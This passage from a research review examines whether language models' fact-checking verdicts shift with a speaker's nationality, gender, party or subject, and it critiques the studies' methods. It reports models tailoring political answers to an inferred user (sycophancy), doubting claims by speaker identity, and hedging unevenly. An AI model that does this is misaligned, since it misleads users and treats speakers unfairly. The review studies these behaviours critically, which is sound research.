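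Other results fit that account. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to an American, and its explanation cited the mismatch with the American system. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about one point more with Chinese authors than with unnamed ones, and slightly less with American ones. General hostility to Chinese people would not explain why the effect reversed on this topic. Germani and Spitale also interpret the effect as an expectation about what people from a country think, not as xenophobia. However, a model's explanation of its rating doesn't prove what caused it, and training that rewards caution on subjects sensitive to Beijing could produce similar results.

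Whatever the cause, the effect is unfair, because a Chinese dissident who writes in favour of a free press would get a lower score than a French journalist with the same text. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because each average comes from hundreds or thousands of ratings. The French and American labels also show that naming a country doesn't lower agreement by itself. It remains unknown whether the same models would call a factual claim false because a Chinese person made it. "Taiwan holds its own elections" is true whoever says it, so whether the claim suits the speaker would be less relevant to a model that judged only its truth.

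### Gender and the missing comparison

In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) had six models judge 8,243 statements from the LIAR dataset as "TRUE" or "FALSE". They gave each speaker three versions of the same job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Where no such forms exist, they added a word, as in "Male Judge". Each model judged every version in five runs with different random seeds.

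Depending on the model, 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts flipped between the male and female versions, and 9.8% to 35.1% differed across the three versions. The second range adds no information beyond the three pairwise flip rates. When three yes-or-no verdicts aren't all the same, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so the second figure is always half the sum of those rates.

Chalehchaleh and colleagues attribute the flips to gender. They don't report how many verdicts flipped between two runs of an identical prompt, however, and they ran the models at their default settings, which normally include some randomness. The flip rates could therefore be mostly noise. If a model gives its usual verdict with probability p, whatever the speaker's gender, the flip rate from chance alone is 2p(1 − p):

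2p(1 − p) = 0.065 when p = 0.97

2p(1 − p) = 0.236 when p = 0.86.

A model that ignored gender completely would still produce the lowest male–female flip rate in the study if it departed from its usual verdict 3% of the time, and the highest if it did so 14% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, had the highest flip rate, and departing from its usual verdict that often would be unsurprising for a model of its size on hard political claims.

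Llama's other results look like noise too. Its flip rates were 23.1–23.6% for all three pairs of titles. Random flips would give nearly equal rates like these, whereas a strong reaction to gender should usually cause more flips for some pairs than for others. Phi-4 14B's rates were also nearly equal, at 14.2–14.6%.

GPT-4.1 Mini, by contrast, flipped its verdicts on 6.5% of statements between the male and female titles, but on 10.4% between neutral and male and 10.9% between neutral and female. If random variation is about the same for every version, it accounts for at most 6.5 points of each rate, so adding a gendered word accounts for at least about 4 points of the two higher rates. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that such words trigger safety training, which makes the answers more consistent. A simpler possibility is that "Male Judge" and "Female Judge" resemble each other more than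 either resembles "Judge".

The direction of the flips is better evidence. Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B called statements false 2.2 to 2.3 percentage points more often when the speaker was a man. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 14B did so 0.7 to 0.8 points more often when the speaker was a woman. All five differences were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 Mini called statements false 0.3 points more often when the speaker was a man, but that difference was not significant.

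Changing the speaker from a man to a woman turned about 129 of every 1,000 Llama 3.2 3B verdicts from "false" to "true" and 107 from "true" to "false". That is a net change of about 2.2 percentage points, and chance alone would seldom produce more than about one, even in a single run of 8,243 statements. The model is therefore slightly more likely to judge a statement false when the speaker is a man, but this reliable part of the effect is a tenth of the flip rate.

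Some of the rest may not be noise. A model might accept claims about childcare more often from women and claims about defence more often from men, which would cancel out in the total but still affect individual speakers. The five runs already contain the data to check this, since comparing the male version in one run with the male version in another would show how much verdicts vary by chance.

In five of the six models, more of the flips were on true statements than on false ones, by up to 8 points. Chalehchaleh and colleagues think gender matters more when nothing in a claim looks obviously wrong. Random flips would produce the same pattern if the models were less certain about true statements, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations either.

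Some of the pairs also break the rule that only the speaker's gender should change. In one published example, GPT-4.1 Mini judged the claim "Everything I have said (on the campaign trail) has been factually accurate" false when it came from a "Former President" and true when it came from a "Former Female President". The "Former President" could be any of several real people, but the United States has never had a female president. The claim is also about the speaker, so its truth depends on who that is.

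LIAR's base rates don't explain why three models doubted men more. Of the 110 statements in the sample whose original job title was female, 57% were false, compared with 44% of the 452 with a male title. The female group is small, but a model that had learned this difference would have doubted women more.

### How the effects compare

The four experiments measured different things, so their figures can't be put on one scale, but they still show where identity made a large difference and where it made a small one.

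| Identity | What the models judged | Largest average shift | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party (Jeoung and colleagues) | Truth | No clear change in the gap between parties for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None |
| Party (Vallejo Vera and Driggers) | Stance on immigration | 17 points | Towards the party's known position |
| Nationality (Germani and Spitale) | Agreement | 24 points | Against Chinese speakers, on most topics |
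| Gender (Chalehchaleh and colleagues) | Truth | 2.3 points | Against men in three models, against women in two |

Identity had a large effect in the two tasks that didn't ask about truth and a small one in the two that did, perhaps because asking for a true-or-false verdict directs a model to the content. But the topics also differ. A party or a nationality implies a position on immigration or Taiwan, while a male job title implies almost nothing about a claim on the state budget. The topic clearly matters, because in the Austrian experiment the party effect vanished on duller subjects even though the task stayed the same. To find out whether the task matters too, researchers would have to ask the same models both whether politically charged claims are true and whether they agree with them.

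The effects also differ in direction. The party effect leaned left or right depending on the label, the nationality effect reversed between Gaza and healthcare, and the gender effect reversed between models. A single tendency to believe favoured groups and doubt others would not produce this pattern. AlDahoul and Zaki's test of job status also counts against such a tendency, since none of their seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more than higher-status ones.

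The experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is the closest evidence on the partisan gap on X. Both models judged Republican statements more harshly even when they weren't told who had made them, and naming the party hardly changed that. If Grok and Perplexity behave similarly, the gap on X comes mainly from the posts themselves rather than the models' knowledge of who wrote them. The models could still be biased, because they could be judging claims too harshly on the topics Republicans tend to discuss.

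### Hiding the speaker

An obvious remedy is to remove the speaker from the prompt. This is easy to do, and it prevents the model from reacting to a name, party or nationality. It is also more reliable than telling the model to disregard the speaker. Vallejo Vera and Driggers told models not to take the party into account, but their labels still varied with the party. For the Greens and the Social Democrats, the shift towards "positive" was even larger than with the original prompt.

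Written instructions can also conflict. *C-MOP* (2026), a paper about software that improves prompts automatically, includes rules from its fact-checking prompts. One is "Never use speaker role, title, or position to infer truth." Another is that the speaker's party must match the party that introduced a policy, and that "any discrepancy is a lie". Software that selects prompts by score alone does not check whether such rules are consistent or fair.

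Some claims can't be checked if the speaker is removed. "I have never voted for a tax increase" has no truth value without a speaker. A name can also help a model or a search tool find the right facts by indicating the date, state and office that a claim refers to. That may be why DeVerna and colleagues named the speaker in their prompts.

The figures for GPT-4 suggest that the loss may be smaller than it looks. Its accuracy was 68% on the statements alone and 71% with the speaker's name, but its discernment hardly changed, staying at about 0.9 for Democrats and rising from 1.0 to 1.1 for Republicans. The name mainly made it less likely to answer "false". GPT-3.5 was slightly less accurate with the name (62%) than without it (65%). Neither model could search the web, where a name would probably help most.

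The same figures show that hiding the speaker would leave GPT-4's difference between the parties at 0.22, because that difference doesn't depend on the label. It would also make the model reject many more true statements from both parties. Without names, GPT-4 wrongly rejected 54% of true Democratic statements and 62% of true Republican ones, compared with 30% and 34% when the prompt named the speaker.

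UZH recommends asking the same question twice, once with the source and once without it, or checking the answer with a second model. The first suggestion works well for finding out whether the source matters if the user repeats each version a few times, since a single changed answer may be chance. It doesn't show which answer is right. The second suggestion is weaker, because all four models in the Zurich experiment agreed less with Chinese authors, and two models that share a bias will confirm each other's answers.

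A compromise is to keep only the facts about the speaker that are needed to check the claim. Software could rewrite "I cut taxes in my state" as "The governor of Ohio cut taxes between 2011 and 2014", with no name or party, and send only that sentence for checking. A knowledgeable model could still work out who the governor was, so the rewriting would reduce the influence of identity without removing it. The speaker's past record could be left out of the verdict but shown beside it, so readers can decide how much it should count.

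## Experiments on whom the claim is about

Researchers can change who makes a claim without changing the claim itself. But the person or group a claim is about is part of the claim, so changing it usually changes the right answer. "Senator Smith voted for the bill" may be true while the same sentence about Senator Jones is false. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses such swaps to create false statements, for example by replacing Paris with Athens in a sentence about the capital of France. A model that accepts the original sentence and rejects the altered one is judging both correctly, not favouring Paris.

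### Four ways around the problem

The problem is smaller when researchers study sentiment rather than truth. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) put politicians' names into fixed sentence templates and had models rate the sentiment towards each person. The models gave left-leaning politicians more positive ratings and far-right figures more negative ones, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. But sentences written to fit any politician contain little that can be fact-checked.

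Tests of truth need another approach, and each of the available ones has a weakness.

| Design | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched false claims | One false claim about each party | The claims may not be equally plausible or equally well known |
| Invented claims | The same made-up story about two senators | The story may suit one senator better than the other |
| Changed wording | The same fact with a kinder or harsher word | The new word may change the meaning |
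| Assigned attitudes | A prompt that tells the model how much it likes a leader | The model may only be playing a role |

A model can't have read a fact-check of an invented claim, but its verdict may still depend on whom the claim is about for reasons other than political bias. For example, a model with no political bias could reasonably find it more likely that a senator from Texas took $40,000 from an oil company than that a senator from Vermont did. Tests that use only false claims, whether matched or invented, also can't measure how often a model calls true claims false.

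### False claims about German parties

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) came closest to changing only whom a claim is about. It used Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool from Germany's Federal Agency for Political Education that records whether each party agrees with a list of policy statements, 38 of them for the 2024 European elections. With these records, the researchers could write a false claim about each party on the same topic, adding or removing a "not" where necessary.

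They put these claims in loaded questions, which take the claim for granted. One was whether voters discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wants to replace the euro with a national currency, which it doesn't. They used six verbs, such as "discover" and "regret", to produce 882 questions. Three models answered each question three times, and seven annotators judged whether the answer rejected the false claim, accepted it or was too vague to classify. To measure what each model knew, the researchers also asked it directly about each party's position, in one version where the right answer was "yes" and another where it was "no". They asked each version three times, which gave six answers.

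GPT-4o answered 77% of the direct questions correctly but rejected only 38% of the falsehoods in the loaded ones. As in the earlier experiments with false premises, the model often failed to reject a falsehood even when it could answer the direct question correctly. Its results also differed a lot between parties. The last two columns use only the strictest category of the direct questions, where all six answers were right. The "position known" figures are calculated from the published percentages.

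| Party | Falsehoods rejected | Falsehoods accepted | Position known | Rejected all three times when known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 39.9% | 40.9% | 49% | 52% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 26.0% | 51.1% | 31% | 50% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 26.1% | 50.9% | 26% | 46% |
| AfD (far right) | 60.5% | 22.5% | 69% | 57% |

GPT-4o rejected falsehoods about the AfD more than twice as often as those about the two centrist parties. But it also identified the AfD's positions most accurately, probably because a party that opposes most EU policies is easy to predict. When it identified a party's position correctly, the gap between parties was much smaller.

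A rough calculation shows how much knowledge matters. GPT-4o rejected the falsehood in all three answers to 44% of the AfD questions and 17% of the CDU/CSU ones. The CDU/CSU questions consist of 72 on which its knowledge was weak, 81 on which it was moderate and 54 on which it was strong. If it had known the AfD's positions only this well, but had kept its AfD rejection rates at each level of knowledge, it would have rejected

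(72 × 25% + 81 × 12% + 54 × 57%) / 207 = 28%

of the AfD falsehoods all three times. Knowledge therefore accounts for about 16 of the 27 points between the two parties, leaving 11 for other causes.

Lachenmaier and colleagues point out that even on questions where GPT-4o's knowledge was weak, it rejected a quarter of the AfD falsehoods all three times. This looks like a reaction to the party rather than to the facts. However, it rests on only 24 questions, formed by combining four claims with the six verbs.

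They also doubt that the pattern is political bias. Die Linke came second, so the model may be copying a human habit of challenging statements about controversial parties, left or right. The AfD is also further from the CDU than Die Linke is from the SPD, and the study included no equally extreme party on the left. The other two models didn't show GPT-4o's pattern. Llama 3 8B rejected falsehoods about Die Linke most often (29%, against 24% for the AfD), and Mistral 7B rejected between 9% and 13% for every party.

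Even if GPT-4o really does reject more falsehoods about the AfD, this wouldn't clearly harm the party, since correcting them gives users a more accurate picture of what it stands for. It would be harmful if GPT-4o also rejected more true claims about the AfD. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to loaded questions with true assumptions but didn't analyse them, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o is better at spotting falsehoods about the party or just more ready to contradict any claim about it.

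### Flattering and hostile falsehoods about world leaders

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) looked for favouritism towards six leaders. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate the leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment.

All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping positively overall, though it put him slightly below neutral on human rights and consistently below Macron. Its rating of Xi was higher in Chinese than in English. The other models showed little bias towards their home countries or owners. Mistral, which is French, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did, and Grok was very positive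 about Zelenskyy, whom Grok's owner, Elon Musk, was criticising at the time.

These ratings are opinions, so Chang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether favourability affects a model's judgements of fact. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek to adopt one of the five attitudes towards a leader, then asked how much the model agreed with false statements about the leaders, one flattering and one hostile for each.

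| Leader | Flattering falsehood | Hostile falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Macron | He offered refuge to American liberals upset about climate policy | His wife is transgender |
| Zelenskyy | He is the "hero of our time" and leads combat missions | He spends millions on luxury goods and villas |
| Putin | He is a strong leader who rides bears | He had all COVID-19 vaccine stockpiles destroyed |
| Trump | He did not really lose the 2020 election | He faked having COVID-19 to win support |
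| Biden | He is the most competent president at international relations | He stole the 2020 election through fraud |
| Xi | Putin knelt before him in Moscow | He was under house arrest during a coup |

Both models agreed much more with the flattering falsehoods as their assigned attitude improved. Agreement with the hostile falsehoods mostly fell, but by much less in GPT-4o. DeepSeek rejected the hostile falsehoods about Macron and Xi whatever its assigned attitude. Chang and colleagues suggest that safeguards against toxic content suppress hostile falsehoods and let flattering ones through, which would make flattery the more effective form of propaganda. They also propose using favourability ratings to predict which falsehoods a model will accept.

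The experiment doesn't support that prediction, because the attitude came from the prompt. A model told to adore Putin may agree that he rides bears because an adoring person might, and the result shows how well it follows the instruction. To test whether DeepSeek's own, milder preference for Xi affects its verdicts, researchers would have to leave the attitude out of the prompt and compare its verdicts on many claims about Xi with those on similar claims about other leaders.

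One falsehood of each kind per leader is also too few. Chang and colleagues took 500 samples at each attitude setting, so the average for each statement is precise, but the statement itself may not be typical. The two kinds of falsehood differ in more than tone. Several of the flattering ones contain an opinion, such as "hero of our time" or "strong leader", and agreement with an opinion should change with the attitude. The hostile ones are mostly factual assertions. This difference could explain much of the result without any safeguard against toxicity.

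A model that rejects a false story about a coup in Beijing, whatever attitude the prompt assigns, is doing what a fact-checker should, so an unchanging response to hostile falsehoods isn't a sign of a problem either. Including true statements in the test as well could have shown whether GPT-4o recognised the hostile falsehoods as false or just avoided criticising the leaders.

### Kinder and harsher words for the same thing

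A third approach changes the wording but keeps the subject and the facts the same. A euphemism is a soft word for something unpleasant, and a dysphemism is a harsh word for something neutral. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives a related example in which a politician on one side "evolved her position" while one on the other "flip-flopped".

In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to German claims from news articles, tweets and fact-checks. They replaced one word in each claim with a politically loaded counterpart, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions". Two annotators checked whether the new version stated the same fact, and accepted 930 of 3,677 pairs. Five annotators also marked whether the new word moved the claim to the left or the right, and whether either word was judgemental (expressed an opinion).

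Six models judged both versions of every claim "true" or "false" in three runs. Jakob and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of the new word changed the odds of a "true" verdict, controlling for the model's verdict on the original claim and the right answer. The table shows their results for the ordinary prompt, converted into odds multipliers. A multiplier of 1 means no effect, and a multiplier of 0.42 lowers a 50% chance of a "true" verdict to about 30%.

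| Model | New word is judgemental | New word leans right instead of left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | × 0.42 | × 0.83 |
| o4-mini | × 0.13 | × 0.92 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | × 0.25 | × 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | × 0.40 | × 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | × 0.36 | × 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | × 0.54 | × 0.57 |

Judgemental words made all six models significantly more likely to answer "false". The political direction of the word had a significant overall effect only in the two Llama models, which were more likely to label the left-leaning versions true. Jakob and colleagues conclude that judgemental wording matters more than political direction. This is clearly right for the first four models in the table, but in Llama 4 Maverick the two effects were about the same size.

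The model o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic topics, so the two effects largely cancelled out in the overall figures.

Telling the models to judge objectively and without regard to politics didn't remove the effect of judgemental words. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 switched from favouring left-leaning wording overall to favouring right-leaning wording on economic topics. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92% of these prompts, which Jakob and colleagues think may be a sign of caution.

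A "false" verdict on a judgemental version may be reasonable. The annotation rules treat "puppet government" as factually equivalent to "government", although "puppet" implies that somebody else controls the government. A careful reader could accept that the government passed a law and still reject the claim that a puppet government did. Loaded words are also probably more common in false claims than in reliable news, so a model could have learned to treat them as a sign that a claim is false.

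That tendency can still work against one side. In the published word list, about twice as many judgemental replacements lean right (such as "climate hysteria" for "climate crisis") as lean left. A model that tends to reject harshly worded claims would therefore reject more of the right-leaning versions, even if politics had no effect on its verdicts. If one party's supporters use more loaded language on X, the same tendency could contribute to the gap in verdicts there.

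The political labels are the weakest part of the study. The annotators agreed little on the direction of the shift (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and most of them held left-wing economic views. GPT-4o mini suggested many of the word pairs. Errors in the labels make the effect of political direction look smaller than it is, so the study's evidence that judgemental words matter is stronger than its evidence that political direction doesn't.

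How often the models answered "true" also varied far more from model to model than with any change in wording. GPT-4o mini answered "true" for 76% of the original claims and o4-mini for only 27%, while about 62% were actually true.

### Models that play a partisan

A prompt can also assign the model a party or ideology instead of an attitude towards one leader. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) set up GPT-5.1 as both a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker of political headlines. They instructed each version to express its side's principles and let it search only news sites from that side.

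This design can't isolate the effect of the persona on verdicts, because the persona and the sources changed together. For example, if right-leaning sites hadn't covered a true story, the right-leaning version might have chosen the third available verdict, "Unverifiable", regardless of its persona. The instructions also told both versions to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, which would tend to make their verdicts more similar.

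The 705 Americans who used these chatbots mostly changed their trust in a headline in the direction of the chatbot's verdict, even when the chatbot had the opposite political leaning. They also followed verdicts that were wrong.

A persona's effect is clearer when the model only has to say how much it endorses a message. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models with a neutral persona seldom strongly endorsed political messages that used persuasion techniques, but endorsements were much more polarised under partisan personas. The left-leaning persona endorsed these messages less than plain ones, while the right-leaning persona endorsed both almost equally. The paper warns against treating these responses as a model's stable political attitudes.

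They aren't a reliable guide to human partisans either. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) gave models the profiles of real survey participants, who had rated false claims about health, climate change and pandemic politics, and asked the models to answer as those people would. The participants' profiles, which included their politics, trust in science and social contacts, explained only 4–23% of the variation in how much they believed the claims or would share them. The models followed the profiles much more closely, giving too much weight to attitudes and too little to social contacts. The strong effect of assigned attitudes in the experiment on world leaders may be a similar exaggeration.

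In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, Hinostroza Fuentes and colleagues (2026) had four models simulate the emotions of personas of different races in response to identical false headlines. The models assigned more negative emotions to Black personas than to White ones. Labelling the headlines as false made the emotions mostly positive in three of the four models but didn't remove the racial difference. The researchers assigned race to the imagined reader and didn't ask the models for a verdict, so the study can't show how models judge claims about Black or White people.

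### Democrats, Republicans and other groups

Few experiments compare verdicts on claims about the two US parties. The research organisation Just Facts describes a related test in *Artificial Ignorance*, published by Issues & Insights. It wrote 100 multiple-choice questions based on falsehoods that the political left or right had spread, and gave them to paid versions of four chatbots.

| Chatbot | Correct on falsehoods from the right | Correct on falsehoods from the left |
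|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the total number of errors imply that 33 questions covered falsehoods from the right and 67 covered falsehoods from the left, so one more error on the first set would lower a score by three points. Just Facts chose the questions and the answers, and nothing shows that the two sets are equally hard. Many of the questions came from the Just Facts website, which some of the chatbots cited.

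Just Facts sorted the falsehoods by who spreads them, not by whom they are about, so even a significant gap would not show a reaction to a claim's subject. One example from the right is Trump's statement that the United States spends more per pupil than any other country. It is about school spending, not about a Republican or a Democrat.

An earlier test did use claims about candidates. In August 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates* reported that five models gave clear and correct answers to 70% of more than thirty questions. Most questions were about Kamala Harris and very few about Trump, so the results can't be compared by party. The results also show how easily an outdated model can look biased. All five models denied that anyone had tried to assassinate Trump that July, probably because their training data ended before the attack.

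A single refusal is also weak evidence. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for a passage supporting a claim about the Trump administration and the singer Billie Eilish, and the model replied that it couldn't verify the claim. The refusal could reflect a tendency to protect Trump, a tendency to protect Eilish, or sensible caution about a dubious story. Only repeating the request with a different administration would help separate these explanations.

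There is even less evidence for other groups. Chalehchaleh and colleagues called their August 2026 work the first systematic study of gender bias in models' detection of fake news, and varied the gender of the speaker. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) includes combinations of ethnicity and religion, such as Arab Christians and Latino atheists, in tests of financial misinformation. It keeps the claim fixed and changes the scenario around it, so it doesn't compare claims about those groups.

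No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare verdicts on matched true and false claims about women and men, ethnic or religious groups, or nations. The Zurich experiment described earlier varied the speaker's nationality rather than whom the claim was about, and Chang and colleagues measured how favourably models rated countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Taiwan and Japan highest, so a developer's location is not a reliable guide to its model's leaning.

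Voting records would allow a better test of political subjects. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used them to compare models' votes on real motions with those of political parties. The models leaned left or towards the centre, and attributing the same motion to a right-conservative party produced a negative bias. That comparison measures which motions a model supports, but the same records could supply claims for a fact-checking test. For a bill that split both parties, researchers could ask a model whether each of four politicians voted yes: a Democrat and a Republican who did, and a Democrat and a Republican who voted no. The wording and the right answers would be the same for both parties, and the test would measure both hits and false alarms. Choosing bills that divided each party in similar proportions would prevent a model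 from scoring better by guessing along party lines.

### How developers test for even-handedness

AI companies publish their own tests of political bias, partly under political pressure. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) note in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that the Trump administration has issued an order against "woke AI", and Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government would require companies selling AI to federal agencies to measure political bias. A reputation for bias also has a practical drawback. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with 2,144 Americans, telling people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive when it tried to correct misconceptions about economics.

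Anthropic's "paired prompts" ask for help with the same topic from opposite political sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for the opposing argument. The aim is to treat both views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The evaluation also covers refusals and whether the model acknowledges opposing perspectives, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

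*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* gives the company's late-2025 scores for even-handedness: 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. An AI model assigns these scores, and the choice of model affects them. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, and its results differed most from the Claude grader's when the model being graded was Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses even though one of them was polite and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked.

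OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* scores answers to realistic, open-ended questions on several kinds of bias. It leaves out behaviour connected with web search, which is a large omission for fact-checking because search results often determine which evidence a chatbot receives.

The companies' tests require different behaviour from tests of verdicts. A request to argue for or against a health law has no right answer, so an even-handed model should put equal effort into both sides. If one person claims that unemployment rose last year and another claims that it fell, at least one of them is wrong, so a model should not treat the claims equally. When giving verdicts, an even-handed model should be as likely to catch a false claim about one party as about another, and as likely to accept a true one.

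A model can therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other. It could write equally good essays for both sides but wrongly reject more true claims about Republicans. It could also favour higher taxes when asked its opinion and still judge claims about tax revenue accurately. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises a Washington Post test of six chatbots' political opinions. Most of them leaned left, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives in 93% of cases. These results don't show which chatbot checks facts most fairly.

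Another problem with tests of opinion is that the answer can depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), all six models gave more right-leaning answers when told the user was a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left by default moved the most. Telling them that the user was on the left changed much less. One explanation is that the models already treat a person asking survey questions about politics as someone who expects a Democrat's answer. Part of their apparent political leaning would then be sycophancy toward the researcher.

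Tests that record only a "true" or "false" verdict can miss problems that the companies' tests are designed to catch. A model might get full marks for correctly calling two claims true, but state one flatly and hedge the other with "arguably" and "it seems". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* treats this uneven hedging as a form of slant.

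## Experiments on training stages and internal representations

Most of the experiments described so far tested finished models, so they can't show when during training a model began reacting to the speaker's identity. Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, so researchers can test each copy on the same claims. In these open models, researchers can also read and alter the numbers the model computes as it processes a claim.

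### From base model to assistant

Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations until its replies resemble them. Preference tuning, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable. Post-training sometimes ends with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic.

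Companies that release open-weight models often publish only the base and final versions. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, also publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 models. It made the Tülu-3 models by applying its own post-training recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Meta also post-trained those base models, so researchers can compare the two recipes from the same starting point.

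### Directions that stand for truth

While a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). This internal state can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If true statements tend to land in one region and false ones in another, the arrow between the two regions is a direction that stands for truth. The simplest way to find it is to subtract averages:

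direction = average state for true statements − average state for false statements.

A tool called a probe gives a new statement a truth score by measuring how far the statement's state lies along this arrow. A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use a method called steering, in which they add the arrow to the state in mid-computation and check whether the answer moves towards "true".

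In an early study, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without telling their software which statements were true. They completed each yes/no question once with "Yes" and once with "No". The software then searched for a direction that gave the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, with the smallest possible

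[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term is small when one of them is near 0, which rules out calling everything 50% likely. Averaged over five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A prompt full of wrong answers cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't hurt the method, so the right answers were still recoverable from the model's internal state. The method's scores are slightly inflated, because it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true" and Burns and colleagues used whichever end scored higher.

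In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) averaged language models' internal representations of simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers also classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Steering LLaMA-2-13B with a direction learned from statements about cities moved its answers to false Spanish translations 85% of the way to its answers to true ones.

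Such a direction might only track how plausible a text sounds. Marks and Tegmark tested this with negated statements, where the false ones are often the more probable text ("Paris is not in France"). Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on these statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later found that wording alone predicted truth little better than guessing on most of these datasets.

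*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models trained to predict text learn to separate true from false because doing so helps them predict what comes next, since true statements tend to appear near other true statements. The paper reproduces the effect in a very small model.

Truth directions are less universal than early results suggested. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified the negated versions almost entirely backwards in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but correctly in the middle layers. Probes also transferred worse to statements that took several steps to check. Checking a PolitiFact claim about a state budget usually takes several steps, so a probe that works on statements about cities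 may fail on political claims.

The truth direction seems to form before post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that it was very similar in base and post-trained models, and that a direction from one could steer the other. The direction linked to refusing harmful requests did change. Post-training could therefore leave a model's representation of truth largely intact and still change which details of a prompt influence it.

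### Whether post-training creates doubt about lower-status posters

AlDahoul and Zaki designed their October 2026 study to find such a change. They paired PolitiFact claims with invented social media accounts and compared posters in service and manual jobs with accountants, executives and physicians. Their software chose each poster's job, age, gender, origin, education and other details at random. The job appeared in a short bio, such as "Line cook in Columbus", in one version and on a labelled profile card in the other. Each checkpoint answered 30,466 prompts about 1,792 claims.

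They measured a job gap. If p is the probability of the answer "False" and z is the function used earlier for discernment,

job gap = z(p for a lower-status poster) − z(p for a higher-status poster).

A positive gap means more doubt about the lower-status poster. When p is near 50%, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.4 percentage points. The effect of post-training is the final model's gap minus the base model's. The table shows this effect for the bio version, with 95% intervals for the two clear results.

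| Model | Post-training | Change in job gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 70B | Tülu-3 | +0.021 (0.007 to 0.036) |
| OLMo-2 32B | Based on Tülu-3 | +0.023 (0.002 to 0.044) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B | Alibaba, Mistral, Google | +0.003 to +0.012, none clearly above zero |

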